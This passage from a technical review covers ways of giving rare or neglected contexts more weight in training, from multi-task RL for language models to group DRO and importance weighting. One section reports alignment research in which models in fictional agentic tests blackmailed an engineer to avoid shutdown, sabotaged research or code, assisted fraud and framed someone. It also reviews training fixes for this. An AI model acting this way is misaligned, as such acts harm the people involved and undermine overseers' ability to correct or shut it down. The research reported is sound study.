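Adaptive weights alone made the tasks more equal largely by making the stronger ones worse. The averages imply that scores on the two stronger tasks fell from about 63% to 45%. ARC had 80% of the weight but supplied only 45% of the usable prompts, so its prompts were usable about a fifth as often as those from the other tasks. Moving from equal weights to 80% ARC would therefore roughly halve the number of usable prompts in a batch, which probably explains part of the decline.

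Most of the improvement over GRPO came from replacing unusable prompts. DAPO, which does this and also clips updates less tightly, accounts for 22 of the 28 points gained on the worst task. Adaptive weights added only four points over the same sampler with equal weights. That gain could be due to chance, since GRPO's worst-task accuracy was 30.3% in this comparison but 34.5% in a timing test of the same length.

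Comparing methods after equal numbers of updates also favours those that generate extra answers, but Multi-Task GRPO keeps its lead on the worst task when computing time is equal. After 80 hours of training each, Multi-Task GRPO scored 53.6% on the worst task, compared with 43.2% for DAPO and 34.5% for GRPO. Their average scores were 60.6%, 59.4% and 53.7%, respectively.

The nine tasks in the second experiment were easy, medium and hard versions of the three puzzles. With λ = 1.2, accuracy on the worst task was 46.3%, compared with about 40% for DAPO and 30% for GRPO. Average accuracy fell as λ rose. Training on one puzzle type at a time reached at most 41.1% on the worst task, and the model got worse at earlier puzzles.

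The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, science questions and ARC. Worst-task accuracy was 37.6% with the method, compared with 25.0% with DAPO and 15.0% with GRPO. The best λ for the worst task ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 across these experiments, so a developer would have to tune it for each new mix of tasks.

### Regrouping prompts by difficulty

One task can contain both trivial and unsolved problems. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups prompts by the model's recent results. The program tracks how often at least one of eight answers to each prompt was correct. It sorts prompts into bins by this rate, starting at 0–10%, and moves them between bins as the model improves.

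They tested two uses of the bins separately. Prompt-GDRO multiplies a prompt's advantages by a weight that grows exponentially with its bin's average loss, up to a cap. Rollout-GDRO changes the number of answers per prompt while keeping the mean at four. In theory, this number should be proportional to the square root of the gradient's variance, so a bin with nine times the variance should get three times as many answers.

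The table shows the chance of at least one correct answer in eight, averaged over several test sets:

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are 5 to 7 points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 9% to 13%. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so some may be too high. The figures measure average performance. In a smaller test on mathematics problems, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with class-based groups and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

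Prompt-GDRO takes its weights from the GRPO loss, which is a poor measure of failure for the reason given above. It concentrated weight on prompts that had at least one correct answer on 60% to 90% of recent visits. A method that targeted the worst group would have favoured the lowest bin. Extra weight would do little there, because most advantages are zero and stay zero when multiplied. Generating more answers per prompt can help. At a success rate of 2%, going from 4 answers to 16 lowers the share of prompts with no correct answer from 92% to 72%.

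*Chem-R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets each chemistry task's share of prompts before reinforcement learning, in proportion to (1 − accuracy)^α. With α = 1, two tasks at 90% and 30% accuracy get 12.5% and 87.5% of the prompts. These shares stay the same even if the weaker task catches up. *PAC* (2026) reallocates answers among tasks during training and finds that the size of the advantages alone is a limited guide to this allocation, which fits the results of Wu and colleagues. For clinical data, *QoQ-Med* (2025) scales rewards by both the frequency of a domain and the difficulty of its questions.

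*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) instead resolves conflicts between the tasks' gradients in each part of the network. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists two more remedies for prompts that produce no gradient: predicting which prompts to skip, and building a substitute signal from the model's uncertainty about each token.

### Rare tasks and rare good answers

The model may seldom answer a task well even when the task is common in training. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called TailRL. When rewards are 0 or 1, TailRL is the same as MaxRL, the method of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). MaxRL maximises the logarithm of the success rate s, which divides a prompt's usual gradient by s, so a success rate of 1% multiplies the gradient by 100. With N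 sampled answers, the multiplier is [1 − (1 − s)^N]/s, which is about 15 for s = 1% and N = 16. The difficulty weight of Zhou and colleagues also divides by the success rate. Neither weighting depends on how often a task occurs, so a rare task that the model does well gets no extra weight. A prompt still produces no gradient if none of its sampled answers is correct.

For rewards between 0 and 1, TailRL maximises the average logarithm of the probability of exceeding a threshold τ:

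∫ log P(reward > τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

At each threshold, the answers that exceed it share one unit of credit. Suppose four of eight answers score 0, three score 0.5 and one scores 1. The four nonzero answers each get 0.5/4 = 0.125 from the thresholds below 0.5, and the best one gets another 0.5 from the thresholds above that, for a total of 0.625. Subtracting the mean credit of 0.125 leaves only the best answer with a positive advantage. With ordinary rewards, the mean is 0.3125, so training also reinforces the three answers that scored 0.5.

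TailRL earned a much higher mean reward than GRPO in a test where the model had to rewrite programs to run faster. The reward was the speed-up, or zero if the new program failed its tests. At the start of training, 2.1% of attempts were correct and faster, and 23.5% were correct but no faster. GRPO learned to copy the original program, which gave a mean reward just below 1. TailRL reached a mean reward of 2.92, and its best program out of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average. However, it also produced incorrect programs more often.

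CVaR gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, whereas TailRL gives it to the best. TailRL is useful when a developer can generate many answers and keep the best one. It doesn't protect users from bad answers when they get only one.

### Chat and agentic settings in alignment training

Alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave, can also neglect some contexts. A model may behave well in conversation but badly as an agent that uses software tools on its own. In fictional test scenarios, for example, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

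In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's alignment training for these models was mostly chat, and that nearly all the reinforcement-learning environments for teaching harmless behaviour lacked tool calls. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training on other skills, but concluded that this gap in coverage was largely responsible. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own account of one generation of its models.

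To test broader coverage, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some chat environments. The users' requests stayed the same, and the model never needed the tools. Behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster during training. The researchers call this effect small but significant in the results section, but substantial in the introduction. These environments did not require the model to act as an agent, so the experiment didn't measure how much agentic practice would have helped.

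Other experiments fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on written examples, without reinforcement learning. The rates below are averages over three kinds of test scenario:

| Training examples | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
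| A larger set of these | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chat advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The chat advice, in which the user rather than the model faced the dilemma, worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the data. This suggests that missing coverage was not the whole problem, because if it were, examples close to the tests should have worked best. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

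The advice also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests, while the effect of training on scenarios like the original tests did not carry over to held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on a known bad context can thus improve the score there without fixing similar problems elsewhere, and it makes that test less useful for finding them.

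*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Kutasov and colleagues used three test scenarios, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, so a rate near zero on them is weak evidence that a model would avoid other kinds of harm.

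## When giving rare contexts more weight does not help

Loss weights, oversampling and worst-case objectives all give neglected contexts more influence on training. This is the right fix if the policy does badly in those contexts only because they had too little influence. It helps much less if there are too few rare episodes, the network can fit every training example anyway, the unusual episodes are corrupted, or the context never appeared in training.

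### Ten episodes remain ten episodes

Suppose a robot's log holds 1,000 episodes, ten of them on ice, and nobody can collect more. If training gives ice half of the total weight, each ice episode gets 5% and each of the other 990 gets about 0.05%. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how much precision this costs. With wᵢ as the weight of episode i:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1 / (10 · 0.05² + 990 · 0.000505²) ≈ 40

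An average over the weighted log is about as noisy as an average over 40 equally weighted episodes, so its effective sample size (ESS) is about 40. The ESS is 550 if ice gets 10% of the weight and 10 if ice gets all of it.

Giving ice half the weight therefore multiplies the variance by about 25. *CAER* (2026), a paper on training networks to predict what an environment does next, bounds the increase in gradient variance by the same factor, 1 + χ², where χ² measures how far the weights are from uniform.

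Extra weight also does not make estimates from the logged ice episodes more accurate. If returns on ice have a standard deviation of 100, the mean of ten episodes has a standard error of 32 at any weight. The weight multiplies the signal and the error equally, so the policy may learn chance features of those ten episodes. The image classifiers of Wang and colleagues probably learned chance features of their training data in the same way under full inverse-frequency weights.

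*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) lists the formula's limitations. The formula uses only the weights, not what the samples contain. If a trainer puts 99 copies of each ice episode in the log, the formula gives an ESS of 1,980, although there are still only 1,000 different episodes, so it should be applied before any copying. The formula also assumes that weights are unrelated to outcomes, as the documentation of the survey-weighting software *balance* (2023) explains. In the earlier example of a rare context with a cost of 1,000, 100 well-chosen episodes were as informative as 99,900 natural ones, but the formula would give them an ESS of about 50.

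The best way to overcome this limit is to collect more episodes from the rare context. Another 490 ice episodes would raise the ESS from 40 to about 1,330, with ice still given half the weight. If collecting more is impossible, a moderate weight on the rare context is usually safer than full balancing.

### Networks that fit every example

Weighting contexts differently matters most when a model can't avoid every error on the training data, because the weights then affect which errors remain. A large network may be able to avoid training errors altogether, in which case the weights matter less.

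Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, this changed how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect. Networks with different weights gave the same label to 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes of nine networks each, which removes some of the chance variation.

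They also removed images from one class and tried to compensate with weights, which is closer to the problem of a rare context. The network still favoured the class with more images. A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of the weights faded.

The shape of the usual classification loss helps to explain this. Let m be an example's margin, which is large when the network is confidently right. For large margins the loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to:

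w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as lowering the margin by 5.5. This is a big change when margins are around 5 but a small one when they are around 100. Margins keep growing as long as training continues. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) develop the theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to methods whose weights change during training, including group DRO. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary average-case training.) The simplest case in the paper is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one parameter setting reachable by such steps fits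 every example exactly. The weights affect the path and speed of training, but every method that reaches zero training error ends at that setting.

For neural networks, the proof requires very wide layers and very long training. It also covers training with a penalty on large parameters. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. For the extra weight to matter, the penalty therefore has to be strong enough to stop the network from fitting its training data.

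### Why group DRO needs regularization

Regularization means anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, such as a parameter penalty or stopping early. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* tested how much it matters on three datasets:

- In Waterbirds, the network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
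- In CelebA, it classifies the hair colour of celebrities. Blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 images.
- In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest group has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

The table gives test accuracy in the worst group, with average-case training first and group DRO second:

| Regularization | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
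| Strong parameter penalty | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | |
| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted at least 99% of the training examples even in the worst group, so group DRO had almost no training error left to redistribute. The paper concludes that group DRO did no better than ordinary training with these settings, which is right for CelebA and nearly right for MultiNLI, but group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

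On the two image datasets, regularization alone lowered accuracy on the worst group. When the network can't fit all the training data, average-case training leaves errors in the small groups, while group DRO shifts errors to the large ones. The strong penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual value, and the same approach did not help on MultiNLI. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

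Small groups still had larger gaps between training and test accuracy (15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group, against 1.0 for the largest). Adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples pushes training toward a lower loss in small groups. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Fixed weights were less reliable than group DRO. After tuning, sampling all groups equally often gave worst-group accuracy within six points of group DRO's on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, it gave 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%).

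Early stopping works partly because weights change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, used four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. Ordinary training separated the two common classes by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, all classes had improved at a similar pace by step 70. In their simplified model, the end state is the same with or without weights. These results describe learning on the training data, so they explain its speed better than accuracy on new examples.

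*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes another remedy, which is to use losses that fall with the margin m like 1/m^α instead of e^(−m). A weight w then has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/α), which still matters however large the margins become.

A trainer can also retrain only the network's last layer, which often has too few parameters to fit every training example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that weighting examples still has an effect in this case. But *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that retraining on held-out data helps the worst group only if those data are better balanced than the training set, so someone still has to find more rare examples.

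### How much carries over to reinforcement learning

These experiments used fixed datasets, so they apply most directly to a policy that learns from a fixed log. An agent in a simulator keeps generating new episodes. If it trains on fresh ice episodes throughout, the gap between its training and test performance on ice should be much smaller, because it can't fit an episode before seeing it. It can still overfit if the simulator has only a few contexts.

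The fading effect of the weights closely resembles the earlier two-action problem with separate parameters, where frequency changed only the speed of learning. When the policy can't tell two conflicting contexts apart, it can't fit both however long it trains, so the weights continue to matter. Early weights may also have a lasting effect that they don't have in supervised learning, because a policy that learns to walk on ice sooner will collect more successful ice episodes to learn from.

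Direct tests in deep reinforcement learning are scarce. The KAIST comparison of mixing weights includes only final returns, so it doesn't show whether an early benefit faded. The closest recent work is on robots that imitate human demonstrations. In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) found that rebalancing the data can improve overall performance, but that every automatic method they examined has weaknesses. One such method compares the policy's loss with that of a reference policy trained on the unweighted data. If even a small share of the demonstrations is poor, the reference policy can be poor too. Their method estimates the best achievable loss for each behaviour and measures how far the policy falls short of it, much as regret does for returns.

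A more decisive experiment would be to train the same agent with several weightings for much longer than usual and track whether the returns in rare contexts converge. Running the experiment on both a fixed log and fresh episodes would show how much it matters that the data change during training.

### Unusual episodes that teach nothing

A broken sensor produces rare embeddings and large losses, just as ice does. Suppose 1% of episodes are corrupted and always have the highest loss. If training uses only the worst 5% of episodes, a fifth of its data is corrupted, and if it uses only the worst 1%, all of its data is. The corrupted episodes stay in the tail because the policy can't learn to predict a random fault.

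In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested two worst-case methods, one of them based on CVaR, on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Both methods were less accurate than ordinary training and fluctuated widely. After the researchers removed the 1,000 hardest-to-fit records from the 5,049 in the training set, both became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did slightly worse and the worst-case methods did much worse.

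Their remedy discards the share ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies the worst-case objective to the rest. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The training method did not need group labels, but the researchers used them to choose the settings and the final model, and found it very hard to choose well without them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

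Discarding the hardest examples can also remove the rare context it is supposed to protect. In one CelebA test, the best fraction to discard (ε) was 0.5%, while the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data. If that group had also been the hardest, more than half of it would have been discarded. Similarly, a robot trainer who discards the worst 1% of episodes could discard every episode on ice.

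Replay that favours large errors can also keep returning to steps with unpredictable rewards. Suppose a step gives a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0, but the error is still 10 every time, so the agent keeps replaying the step. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) instead favours steps where more data could reduce the agent's uncertainty. On Atari games, it outperformed a standard method that learns the distribution of returns.

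For policies that learn from recorded actions, Hu (2025) derives a bound on the damage in *CAWR*. If a share ε of the recorded actions is bad, the learned action shifts by at most:

ε · (average of weight × distance from the good action, over bad actions) / (average weight)

If 1% of actions are bad and lie at a distance of 0.5, the limit is 0.005 under equal weights. The limit would rise to 0.1 if a rarity score gave those actions 20 times the average weight. Hu studies poor exploration, where the weights depend on how good an action was, but the same calculation applies to rarity weights. The proposed remedies are a loss that limits the influence of distant actions and a filter that replays bad actions less often.

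Sensor faults are easier to handle when the hardware reports them, because a trainer can then remove the affected episodes and keep the valid episodes on ice. If the robot will meet the same faults in use, though, they should be treated as a separate context, and the policy should learn to cope with them.

### Contexts missing from training

Reweighting can't help with a context that has no training episodes. In worst-case training, the adversary can by definition change the probabilities of events in the training distribution but can't add new events. Importance weights have the same restriction, as Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) note in *Weighted Risk Invariance*.

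Giving a context more weight cannot help if it is missing from the training data, but a policy may still succeed there by generalizing from related contexts. Zhai and colleagues recommend more varied data or a better starting point, such as a network pretrained on a large dataset. Wong and colleagues train models to rely on features whose relation to the answer stays the same across environments. This helps only if the relation also holds in the new environment.

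A policy can also infer its context from recent experience and adapt as it acts, as Benad and colleagues' policies did. But adaptation takes time, and a robot may fall before it adapts to a slippery floor.

The last resort is a fallback, such as stopping or calling a person when the context looks unfamiliar. Suppose an alarm stops policy A, from the first example, in 90% of episodes on ice and mistakenly in 2% of all others. If stopping gives a return of 0, the policy's return on ice rises from −200 to −20, while its average falls only from 93.4 to 93.3. The alarm needs no training episodes on ice, but it will miss ice if the encoder gives ice the same embedding as a familiar floor.

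### Finding the cause

Before changing any context's weight, a trainer should confirm the low return with new episodes. To help find the cause, the trainer can then train two more policies: a specialist trained only on the suspect context, and a shared policy that receives the true context as an input.

| Observation | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Return is low even on the rare cases used in training, and rises when their share goes up | Too little weight | Loss weights, oversampling or a worst-case objective |
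| Return is high on the rare cases used in training but low on fresh ones from the same context | Too little data | New episodes; until then, moderate weights and stronger regularization |
| The shared policy does well with the true context as an input but badly without it | A context the policy cannot identify | A longer memory, a better encoder or sensor, or early test movements; a cautious compromise if the evidence comes too late |
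| The specialist also fails, even with plenty of practice | Possibly an unsolvable context | A fallback, and regret in place of raw return so that minimax training doesn't fixate on it |

A specialist policy trained only on a rare context can fail even if the context is solvable, because it may never have had a success to learn from. Starting some training episodes close to the goal tests for this. If the specialist succeeds but the shared policy fails even when it is given the true context and that context has more weight in training, the contexts probably conflict. Separate networks or a small set of policies may then work better.

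In the KAIST pendulum test, the shared policy failed on short pendulums, possibly because it could not identify them. Giving the policy each pendulum's mass and length would help to show whether this was the cause.
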